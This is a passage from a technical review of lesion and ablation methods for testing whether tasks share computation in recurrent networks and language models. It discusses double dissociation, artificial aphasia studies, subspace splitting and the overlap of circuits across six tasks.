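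Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module". Both accept that the two pathways matter to different degrees for the two kinds of word. Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot be a general principle for discovering how the mind is organised, and that researchers must weigh each case along with other evidence. Even a single dissociation can count against a specific theory. For example, patient WB read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones, a pattern that is hard to reproduce in some connectionist models of reading.

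Chater's standard suits language models well. A double dissociation between two sets of directions is good evidence that the two sets matter to different degrees for two tasks, but it does not show that either set is used for only one task.

### Three lesions in a residual stream

To apply this reasoning to tasks A and B, a researcher can divide the directions in their subspaces into three groups. A-only directions lie only in A's subspace, B-only directions lie only in B's, and shared directions lie in both. The researcher ablates each group separately and measures performance on both tasks each time.

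Ablating the A-only directions tests whether the model can lose A and keep most of B. If performance on B falls as far as performance on A, either the ablation does general damage or those directions also matter to B. Ablating the B-only directions tests the reverse, which guards against the possibility that A is just the more fragile task. If each ablation mainly harms its own task, the result is a double dissociation, which shows that the method can cause selective damage in this model.

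Ablating the shared directions tests whether both tasks need something in the overlap. A joint loss is still an association, but it is easier to interpret once the other ablations have shown that A and B don't always fail together. The joint loss could still come from background directions, since these would also end up in the shared group. A model with separate computations for A and B and a common background would produce the same results in all three ablations as a model with a shared computation.

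Researchers can add a third task, C, that should not need the supposed shared computation. Suppose ablating the shared directions harms A and B but spares C, while ablating directions specific to C harms C but spares A and B. This double dissociation between the pair and C would show that the overlap does not consist only of directions that every task needs. A and B could still use the shared directions for separate computations, and the researchers would need patching to rule that out.

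All these ablations need to remove similar amounts of activation. The label "A-only" describes how the researcher found the directions, and the model may still use them for B, just as both pathways in Plaut's network served both kinds of word.

### Artificial aphasia in language models

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, looked for aphasia-like patterns in five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They lesioned one matrix in one layer at a time by zeroing about 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its weights. Each layer has four matrices in attention, which moves information between tokens, and three in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

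The damaged models answered 20 prompts that tested connected writing, comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia.

Feed-forward lesions produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers and attention lesions in 56.8%. Feed-forward lesions led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and to the sound structure of words, as far as text can reveal it. This resembles a faint double dissociation. The largest shift that Roll and colleagues list for feed-forward lesions is 2.2 percentage points above the average for all lesions, so most of the damage was common to both types. The contrast appeared in all five models and remained after Roll and colleagues matched lesions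 for the total number of symptoms, so it is probably real, but it is much weaker than the contrast between PW and CAV.

Lesions in the earliest layers were the most likely to shorten sentences and remove small grammatical words, and several problems with meaning also peaked in the first half of the network. Problems with fluency and word sounds peaked about 60% of the way through, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues rescaled every symptom to its own range, so these results show where each symptom was most common but not how large the differences were.

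The models' symptoms differed from those of patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the AphasiaBank texts, while failure to find a word appeared in 0.3% and 22.2%, respectively. In a smaller set of texts that human experts had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the AphasiaBank texts, compared with three in the models' outputs. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasic syndromes depend on how the human brain is organised and do not result from just any disruption of language. Part of the reason may be that a stroke damages adjacent brain regions together, whereas the zeros in the models' matrices were placed at random.

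Roll and colleagues caution that lesions can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training. They therefore treat the symptoms as results of a stress test rather than as a description of what the damaged part normally does. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so the use of zero is unlikely to explain the contrast, although average weights can also produce abnormal activations.

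They did not lesion the residual stream and draw no conclusions about it. Zeroing a whole weight matrix is much coarser than deleting a few directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions returned only when they damaged several layers at once. Larger models may compensate better for damage.

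*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to separate aphasic speech from "model scrambles", which are failures such as loops and stray brackets that resemble no patient's speech. It then searched for small sets of attention heads whose removal would make a model's output look aphasic. In the main comparison, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and the other four produced scrambles. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped substantially.

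Searching for a lesion that causes a chosen deficit carries the same risk as publishing only the most striking patients, because there are so many possible sets of heads that removing some of them may cause the deficit whatever those heads normally do. But the category for scrambled output would also be useful in tests of shared subspaces. A model that prints only stray brackets will fail both A and B, and someone who measured only accuracy would count that as an association.

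## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Researchers who lesion a language model rarely know beforehand which tasks share a computation, so they cannot easily check what a pattern of deficits means. They can check this in a small recurrent network by training it on a set of simple tasks, some of which need the same operation, and then measuring its performance on each task after a lesion.

A recurrent network has a single vector of unit activities, its state, which it updates at every time step. Leaving out a little random noise, the update is

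h(t+1) = 0.8 h(t) + 0.2 σ(W h(t) + V u(t) + b),

where u is the input, W, V and b are learned, and σ is a fixed activation function that sets the range of each unit's output. As in the residual stream, much of the old vector carries over and each step adds to it. All the tasks therefore have to use the same few hundred numbers.

### Clusters of units

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, most borrowed from experiments on animals. The stimuli are directions on a circle, which arrive through either of two channels. Other inputs identify the task and signal when to respond. In the Go task, the network must respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in Anti it must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, a decision-making task, two stimuli arrive through channel 1 and the network must choose the stronger. DlyDM1 adds a delay between the two stimuli, so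 the network must also remember the first.

For each unit and task, Yang and colleagues calculated the task variance, which measures how much the unit's noise-free activity varies across the task's stimuli. A unit that responds differently to each direction in Anti but barely changes in DM1 has a high task variance for Anti and a low one for DM1. The units fell into about a dozen clusters, each containing units with similar task variances across the tasks. Task variance misses any unit whose activity stays constant throughout a task, such as one that only signals which task is under way, even if the task depends on that unit.

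Yang and colleagues silenced one cluster at a time and tested the network on all 20 tasks, because the profiles alone could not show what the clusters did. They identified a cluster specialised for the Anti tasks and two more for decisions based on channel 1 and channel 2. Another cluster's activity varied with the stimuli in both ordinary and delayed decision tasks. The clusters seemed to correspond to operations shared by several tasks rather than to individual tasks.

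### What a dynamical motif is

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks to explain why these lesions were so selective. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has since adopted the same set of tasks, partly because their shared structure makes the trained networks easier to interpret.

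When the inputs stay constant, the update leaves some states, called fixed points, unchanged. Nearby states move towards a stable fixed point and away from an unstable one. Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as the movement around a set of fixed points that carries out a computation for a given input.

In the MemoryPro task, for example, the network receives a direction, must retain it after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. During the memory period, the network has a ring of fixed points, each representing a different direction. The state moves to one of these points and stays there, which preserves the direction. The ring is orthogonal to the output weights, so the state's position on it does not yet affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into alignment with the output weights and the network responds.

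Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks used the same motif by changing the input from one task's to the other's in steps of 5% and locating the fixed points at each step. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept its stability, and the motifs as distinct if it jumped or changed stability. They caution that a different path between the inputs might have revealed a smooth connection between motifs they counted as distinct.

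In a network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, which requires a response opposite the stimulus, activity on the two tasks diverged while the stimulus was present. Activity on both tasks then occupied the same ring, where its position depended on the response direction. A stimulus at 30 degrees in MemoryAnti and one at 210 degrees in MemoryPro both require a response at 210 degrees, so they should lead to the same part of the ring. The two tasks therefore share both a subspace and the way response direction is encoded in it.

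Larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units is unlikely to explain the sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks share motifs because the tasks have steps in common.

### Deficits that follow an operation

Driscoll and colleagues then lesioned groups of units whose activity varied strongly during particular operations, by setting their output to zero for the whole trial. The table gives examples of what each of six lesions disrupted and spared. In the two integration tasks, the network compares the strength of two stimuli from one channel and remembers the result. In the category task, it judges whether two directions fall in the same half of the circle.

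| Operation of the lesioned units | Disrupted | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | Response stage of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti | Stimulus stage of both |
| Reversing the direction | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Handling channel 1 | Integration on channel 1 | Integration on channel 2 |
| Handling channel 2 | Integration on channel 2 | Integration on channel 1 |
| Remembering a category | Category task | Integration on channel 1 |
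| Remembering a direction | Integration on channel 1 | Category task |

The channel lesions form a double dissociation between the two integration tasks, and the memory lesions form another between integration and categorisation. The two integration tasks later use the same ring to remember a direction, but either can fail alone when a lesion affects a channel that only it needs. A researcher who saw only the channel lesions might wrongly conclude that the two tasks had nothing in common.

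The same pattern in a language model would be evidence of shared computation. A lesion to a shared operation should impair the tasks that use it and spare those that don't, even when the tasks look alike in other ways. Ideally, the damage should also appear at the stage where the operation happens. After the delayed-response lesion, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally in both memory tasks, but the ring no longer rotated properly into line with the output weights. General damage would probably have disrupted the earlier stage too.

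The six lesions are chosen examples from one network of 128 units. Driscoll and colleagues plot the loss of performance on each task but don't report the numbers in the text. They acknowledge that the boundaries between clusters are somewhat arbitrary, and they merged neighbouring clusters for both memory lesions. The results fit those of Yang and colleagues, who lesioned every cluster they found, so the pattern is less likely to come from a lucky choice of examples.

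Zeroing is also less disruptive here than in many language models. Training penalised activity in these networks, so units tend to stay near zero unless a task uses them. Setting a unit to zero mostly returns it to a value it often takes, unlike zeroing the huge constant activations in LLaMA2-7B.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested for reuse without damaging the networks. They first trained networks on DelayAnti, which involves reversing a direction, and MemoryPro, which involves remembering one. They then froze all the connections and taught the networks MemoryAnti by adjusting only the input that identifies the new task. These networks learned about as quickly as others that had first practised all 14 remaining tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks did not include reversal learned much more slowly and had to form a new motif for reversal. The lesions show that a task needs a motif, and this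 result suggests that a new task can use existing motifs with little change.

### Splitting a state whose units are mixed

Clusters of units are easy to lesion, but not every network has them. Yang and colleagues found more than five clusters in over 80% of the networks they trained with softplus or ReLU, activation functions that never give negative outputs. About 80% of the networks trained with tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, formed only two clusters, the minimum the method allowed.

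Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings in tanh networks, but along directions that involved many units. They argue that networks keep interfering motifs in perpendicular subspaces, which favours separate units if activity cannot be negative. Two non-negative patterns are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, because their dot product is a sum of non-negative terms. If activity can be negative, perpendicular patterns can share units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' networks with tanh cut off at zero had no negative activity either and still formed few clusters.

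Residual-stream directions also usually involve many coordinates, so tanh networks are the closer comparison for a language model. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for lesions that would work in such networks. They multiply the state h by a square matrix Q and divide the result into three parts:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

Training adjusts Q so that a linear readout can produce the correct answers to task A from z_A and to task B from z_B. z_rest holds everything else. Ablating a part means setting it to zero, undoing the transformation with Q⁻¹ and letting the network continue, with these steps repeated at every time step.

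They compare three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the units, so it can separate the tasks only if they depend on different units. An orthogonal matrix rotates the state, so ablating one part of the rotated state is the same as projection ablation. An invertible matrix can also stretch and slant the axes, so the parts for A and B do not have to be perpendicular.

Axes that are not perpendicular can affect an ablation even in two dimensions. Suppose A's value a and B's value b produce the state (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). With a = 1 and b = −1, the state is (0.4, −0.8). Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves (0.4, 0), where the first coordinate still mixes the two values. Inverting the matrix that maps (a, b) to the state recovers a = 1 and b = −1. Setting b to zero and mapping back then gives (1, 0), which removes B's value without changing A's.

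### The double dissociation index

To score a split, Saha and colleagues measure four losses of accuracy. Ablating z_A should produce an intended loss on task A and as little collateral loss as possible on B, and ablating z_B should do the reverse. The double dissociation index is

DDI = max(smaller intended loss − larger collateral loss, 0).

For example, if the intended losses are 50 and 40 percentage points and the collateral losses are 10 and 5, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The index is zero if neither ablation has an effect, if both ablations ruin both tasks, or if only one ablation is selective (a single dissociation).

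Saha and colleagues trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues. They then tried to separate Anti from DM1, which they regard as sharing no computation.

| How the state was split | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By an orthogonal matrix | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By an invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation raised the tanh network's score for units only to 0.08. The network therefore has parts that matter mainly to one task or the other, but no sorting of its units comes close to isolating them. Lesioning single units or attention heads could miss a similar separation in a language model.

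The maximum possible index depends on the tasks. In a task that Mante and colleagues devised in 2013, a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour together, and a context signal determines which one it must judge. Each judgement has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to about 87% accuracy on this task. An ablation that reduces one of these networks to guessing therefore lowers its accuracy by only about 37 points, which limits the index to about 0.37. The invertible split scored about 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each judgement, roughly three quarters of that maximum. Splits by units or by an orthogonal matrix scored near zero at every size tested.

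The same networks show that a direction can predict a task variable without mattering to the task. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and the one that best predicted colour. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance and were almost perpendicular. Deleting them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks evidently did not depend on those single directions.

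### Whether the transformation creates the separation

An invertible matrix is so flexible that it might separate any two tasks, whatever the network does, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. For each of the ten Mante networks, they tried 100 random matrices that stretched the state by the same amounts as the learned one but in other directions. The average index was 0.0009 for these random matrices, compared with 0.261 for the learned ones. Matrices trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010.

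Random matrices are a fairly weak control, for the same reason that random ablations are in language models. Shuffled answers are a better check for overfitting, but they contain no real structure for the optimiser to find.

Task pairs known to share a computation provide a better control. DM1 and DlyDM1 require the same comparison, as do DM1 and CtxDM1, though CtxDM1 also requires the network to ignore stimuli from the other channel. The same procedure, with real answers, should not produce a double dissociation for these pairs. Saha and colleagues picked the best result across all the subspace sizes and limits on stretching they tried, and the index still never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks, so the procedure's flexibility alone evidently does not guarantee a separation.

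The way Saha and colleagues select the matrix during training may still make the method look better than it is. Every 100 rounds, they score the matrix on a proxy for the index, and they keep the version with the best score. They measure the final effects on new trials, which limits the risk of overfitting, but the matrices they report are still the ones that looked most separable.

A high index is also compatible with shared computation. The motion and colour judgements both end in a choice between the same two responses. Ablating the motion subspace could remove motion evidence before it reaches a decision step that both judgements use. The index would then be high because the evidence is separable, even if the rest of the computation were shared. Anti and DM1 also require responses on the same circle of directions, so calling them entirely separate is probably too strong.

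### Retrieval in language models

Saha and colleagues apply their method to syntax and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They average each sentence's activations over its tokens and train the matrix to place paraphrases close together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical template close together in another. They then check which sentences are nearest neighbours in each subspace, but they do not ablate anything to see how the models' behaviour changes.

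The syntax score is the proportional drop in retrieval of matching templates when one uses the meaning subspace instead of the syntax subspace. The meaning score is the proportional drop in retrieval of paraphrases when one uses the syntax subspace instead of the meaning subspace. With an invertible matrix and only the nearest neighbour counted, Pythia 410M scored 0.94 for syntax and 0.66 for meaning. With the permutation, it scored 0.33 and 0.16. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning result may be partly due to words that paraphrases share.

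Retrieval shows that a linear transformation can separate the information in the activations, but not that the model uses the two subspaces for different purposes. The motion and colour directions found by regression show that a direction can carry information the model makes little use of. The paper's abstract says that syntax and meaning dissociate under ablation, but its discussion leaves behavioural tests of the language and vision models to future work.

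### What the remainder contains

In the Mante networks, Saha and colleagues also ablated the remainder. The table gives the average accuracy across networks.

| Part ablated | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Removing the remainder lowers the networks' performance by about 15 percentage points on each judgement. Saha and colleagues conclude that the remainder contains or supports information that is "shared or redundant" rather than specific to one task. Shared information and redundant information are different explanations for the drop, and others are possible.

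The remainder could include the step that turns evidence into a choice, in which case both judgements would get worse because they share a computation. It could also contain some motion and colour information, in separate directions that the training failed to assign to either task. Or it could contain background activity that keeps the units in their normal working range.

The results fit poorly with strong redundancy, in which the remainder holds a backup copy good enough to replace the motion subspace. Ablating the motion subspace while leaving the remainder intact yields a motion accuracy of 0.508, close to chance. The remainder could still add weaker evidence that helps when the motion subspace is intact.

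The nearly equal losses do little to distinguish between these explanations. The motion and colour judgements have the same kinds of input, the same responses and the same accuracy before the ablation, so losing a common step, similar amounts of separate information or background activity would probably affect both about equally. The remainder may also be much larger than the other parts. If the motion and colour subspaces have 15 dimensions each, the remainder has 226 of the network's 256, so ablating it is a far less specific intervention.

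Testing only two tasks cannot distinguish the explanations, because both tasks should get worse under every explanation. The Mante networks have no third task to test, but the networks trained on 11 tasks have nine others. Researchers could split the state for Anti and DM1, ablate the remainder and test the other nine tasks. Worse performance on all nine would suggest that the remainder carries background activity or a step that every task needs, while worse performance only on tasks that share a particular operation would suggest that it carries that operation. The remainder would also include whatever is specific to the other tasks, so researchers would need to ablate smaller pieces of it to see which tasks get worse together.

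## Circuit parts shared by six language-model tasks

Language models can perform many tasks, so researchers can check whether the parts that matter for two tasks also matter for others. Most such studies compare circuits. A circuit is a small set of model parts and the connections between them that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. The parts are usually attention heads and feed-forward (MLP) blocks.

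Comparing circuits identifies the parts that tasks share, not the directions, and tasks can share one without the other. If an MLP block writes along one direction during task A and a perpendicular direction during task B, the tasks share that block but no subspace. Tasks can also share a subspace but no parts if different blocks write along the same direction.

### Repairing one task with another task's circuit

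*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that look different but both require copying the right item from a list. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

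They found the circuits by patching attention heads, starting with those that directly affect the answer and working backwards. In the IOI task, some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then signal the model to ignore that name, and mover heads copy the remaining one. In Colored Objects, many of the same heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list. Other heads pass on which object it is, and mover heads copy its colour. The two circuits contain 32 heads altogether and share 25 of them, or 78%.

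GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the IOI task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from their role in the IOI task.

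The repair is better evidence of shared computation than the 78% overlap because, like patching from one task to another, it tests whether a signal has the same effect in both tasks. However, it shows that the heads can do the same job for colours, not that they normally do. Before the repair, the inhibition heads slightly hindered the model on Colored Objects.

The 78% overlap alone could reflect heads used in every task. Merullo and colleagues point out that the IOI circuit in the smaller GPT-2 Small shares almost nothing with that model's circuit for choosing a later year, so overlap is not inevitable. But they patched only attention heads, not the MLP blocks, which make up most of what unrelated tasks share.

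### Finding and ablating six circuits

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They tested five models: two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B.

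For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they wrote a corrupted version with a different answer and estimated how much each part contributed to the original answer. Patching every part separately would be slow, so their main method, EAP-IG, approximates the effect as

score = (activation on corrupted prompt − activation on original prompt) · average gradient.

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the right answer changes with the activation, and the method averages it over five points between the two prompts. A second method, RelP, replaces this gradient with a signal that traces contributions backwards through the network. In the main experiments, each prompt's circuit is the top-scoring 10% of parts, and the task's circuit contains every part that appears in at least half of those circuits.

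Li and Subramani did all this twice. In one version, the parts were "components" (whole attention heads and MLP blocks), of which each model has between 234 and 1,188. In the other, the parts were individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, and each model has at least 229,000 of these.

Deleting 10% of a model could do damage whatever the deleted parts do. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a capacity-matched control, a random set of parts from outside the circuit with the same number of each type. They define the circuit's necessity as

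necessity = (accuracy after control ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / intact accuracy.

Component circuits found with EAP-IG had an average necessity of 0.56, so ablating them did much more damage than ablating the controls. Those found with RelP averaged only 0.11.

The control cannot always match the circuit exactly. The Addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. Ablating a control made only of attention heads would probably do less damage, which would make the circuit look more necessary than it is.

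### The specificity gap

Necessity does not show that a circuit is specific to its task, because a part that every task needs would pass the same test. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. If D(A, B) is the loss of accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit, the specificity gap for A is

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B.

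Suppose the model loses 60 percentage points on Addition when the Addition circuit is ablated, and an average of 58 when one of the other circuits is ablated instead. The gap is 2 points, so the Addition circuit matters hardly more to Addition than the other circuits do. Because the measure compares ablations on the same task, it does not require deciding whether ten points on one task are equivalent to ten on another. It also does not depend on the random controls.

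The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in the main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation.

| Parts | Method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Neuron circuits are clearly more specific to their tasks than component circuits, which are barely specific at all. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap is about 13 points each. It is close to zero in the other three models.

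The overlap between circuits follows the same pattern. Li and Subramani measure overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Component circuits found with EAP-IG have an average overlap of 0.56 across pairs of tasks, whereas two random sets that each contained 10% of the parts would score about 0.05. For neurons, the overlap is close to zero for almost every pair except the two ARC sets. Changing the method lowers the overlap more than changing the task does. EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the *same* task overlap by only 0.23.

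Part of the contrast between components and neurons may come from how much of the model each ablation removes. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for Addition consists of about 24 of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22. The other five circuits each contain about 19 blocks or more, and a model without three quarters of its MLP blocks would probably fail at any task, which would make a gap near zero almost guaranteed.

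The neuron circuits in the same model contain about 2,200 of its 240,000 MLP neurons on average, or roughly 1%, and ablating them leaves every attention head intact. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons in each prompt's circuit from 10% to 30%, the average gap across models fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points for EAP-IG. When they kept only the top 1% at the component level, the Addition circuit was specific in most models.

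On average across tasks and models, neuron circuits contain a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that matter for any one prompt, compared with 88.6% for component circuits. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

A further experiment by Li and Subramani on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns so that a few of them can approximate each activation. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts to find a task subspace could similarly keep the prompts' shared wording and lose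 the computation.

### Shared and exclusive parts

For each pair of tasks, A and B, Li and Subramani also divided the component circuits into a shared core, the parts only in A's circuit and the parts only in B's. They ablated each group separately, using only parts that appeared in every prompt's circuit.

Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except Addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Ablating Addition's exclusive parts, however, removed 95% of accuracy on Addition and 25% on the other tasks.

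The Addition result shows that disrupting whole components can selectively harm one task. It is only a single dissociation, because no other task had exclusive parts whose disruption harmed that task and mostly spared Addition. Li and Subramani suggest that the other tasks' exclusive parts may be noise from the attribution method, or may matter but be unable to support the task on their own.

As with any joint loss, the damage from ablating the shared core could be due to background directions. Li and Subramani describe a matched control for the exclusive parts but not for the shared core, so the core's larger effect may be partly due to its size or its many MLP blocks.

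### Seventeen parts in every circuit

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The circuit for a single prompt contains on average 17 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Six random sets of those sizes would share about four blocks. Fourteen is well above that, so the tasks tend to rely on the same blocks, although this alone does not show what the blocks do.

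The three heads are easier to interpret because one can record which tokens they attend to. Li and Subramani did this at the last token of 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

The head in layer 4 is an attention sink and is probably part of the background. The head in layer 9 divides its attention. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

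The head in layer 15 is the best candidate for a shared computation. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in Addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. It may be finding the items that the question is about, which would be a step in all three tasks. But attention shows only where a head reads from. The head could pass on different information in each task, and later layers could use that information in unrelated ways.

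Li and Subramani see these results as preliminary evidence that the common parts are general-purpose. They did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which they suggest may store knowledge, adjust information about position or turn tokens into a form that later layers can use. They ablated the shared cores of pairs of tasks, but did not ablate the 17 parts as a group.

### The MLP backbone in grammar and reasoning tasks

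*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compares formal and functional language tasks. Formal tasks test whether a model gets the form of language right, for example by making a verb agree with its subject. Functional tasks require something more, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. Neuroscientists have found evidence that different brain regions handle these two kinds of ability, and Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

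Their circuits consist of connections between components. To choose a circuit's size, they measured its faithfulness. They replaced every activation passing along a connection outside the circuit with its value on a corrupted prompt, and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (intact score − corrupted score).

In one illustration, the intact model scores 3.51, the fully corrupted model −2.41 and the circuit 3.29. The circuit therefore recovers 5.70 of the 5.92 points between the corrupted and intact models, a faithfulness of about 0.96. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These circuits contained between 0.4% and 4.8% of all connections on average.

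The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, so formal tasks do not share a distinct set of connections. Both values are low but well above the overlap with random circuits, which was mostly below 0.02. Even three differently worded versions of the same task overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31. IOI and Colored Objects again had a relatively high overlap, this time in an analysis that included the models' MLP blocks.

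Every circuit in every model contained all the MLP blocks. About 69% of the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another, and these connections spanned the whole depth of the network. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Because it extends beyond the early layers, it cannot consist only of low-level input processing.

Excluding the backbone shrank the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The same pairs of tasks still overlapped most. If the exclusion had halved every circuit by removing only connections common to all of them, any two circuits would originally have overlapped by at least a third. It must also have removed other connections, probably many of those attached to MLP blocks. The remaining overlap is evidence that the tasks share more than the backbone, although it could still include attention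 sinks and other background.

### Using one task's circuit for another task

Hanna and colleagues also tested cross-task faithfulness by keeping task A's circuit intact, corrupting everything outside it and measuring how well the model performed task B. This tests whether A's circuit is sufficient for B, but not whether it is necessary.

The median score was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal task and a functional one, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group supplied the circuit. When tasks were grouped by which circuits performed them best, all the formal tasks were separated from the functional ones. The separation was clearer for circuits made of components or individual activation coordinates. There seems to be a division between the two groups, but a typical circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another task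 of the same kind.

Some pairs did much better. Circuits for several functional tasks worked almost perfectly on versions of those tasks without ordinary sentences, such as a list of objects and letters, although the circuits for the two versions had an overlap of at most about 0.5. Hanna and colleagues suggest that several combinations of a model's parts may be able to perform the same task. A low overlap therefore does not rule out shared computation.

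Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, ran a similar test on tasks known to share steps. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, then found circuits of individual activations. The "repeat" operation writes a string twice, so it should include copying. Its circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, while the circuit for copying never repeated them correctly. The circuits for reversing a string and for moving its first symbol to the end copied correctly only 0% and 16% of the time, so ablating the rest of the network does not by itself make a circuit copy.

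Repeating would produce this one-way pattern if it used the copying computation and added another step. If the circuits were made of whole components, one task's circuit working on another task would be weaker evidence of shared computation. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, and a circuit that includes the block for task A also includes any neurons that only task B uses. Large circuits have an advantage for the same reason, and Hanna and colleagues found that circuit size did influence the scores.

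### If the reuse is real

Li and Subramani acknowledge that they may be wrong to treat low specificity as a flaw. Training may lead models to develop general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and reuse them across many tasks. Circuits for different tasks would then overlap because the tasks share computation. Driscoll and colleagues found such reuse in recurrent networks, where one lesion could disrupt every task that needed a delayed response.

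The tasks share almost no neurons, which counts against this reading for the MLP blocks. If Addition and science questions used the same computation inside a block, we would expect more of the same neurons to matter for both. The blocks may instead hold different computations for different tasks. But neuron circuits miss most of what matters for individual prompts, and a computation can be spread thinly over many neurons, as in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

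Ablating the 17 common parts together would help to decide whether they are background for every task or carry an operation that only some tasks need. The control could be to ablate Llama-3.2-3B's other 14 MLP blocks and three other heads. The tests should include tasks that do not require retrieving anything from a list, such as continuing ordinary text grammatically. If the model fails at those tasks as badly as at the original six, the 17 parts are probably background. If the model can still do them, the six tasks may share an operation that not every task needs.

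Patching could then test what the parts contribute. Researchers could redirect the attention of the head in layer 15 from one name to another in IOI and from one digit to another in Addition. If the head does the same job in both tasks, the model should answer each prompt as though the newly selected item were the relevant one. If the answers change this way in IOI but not in Addition, that would suggest that the tasks share the head without sharing its computation.

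## A subspace shared by all tasks during text generation

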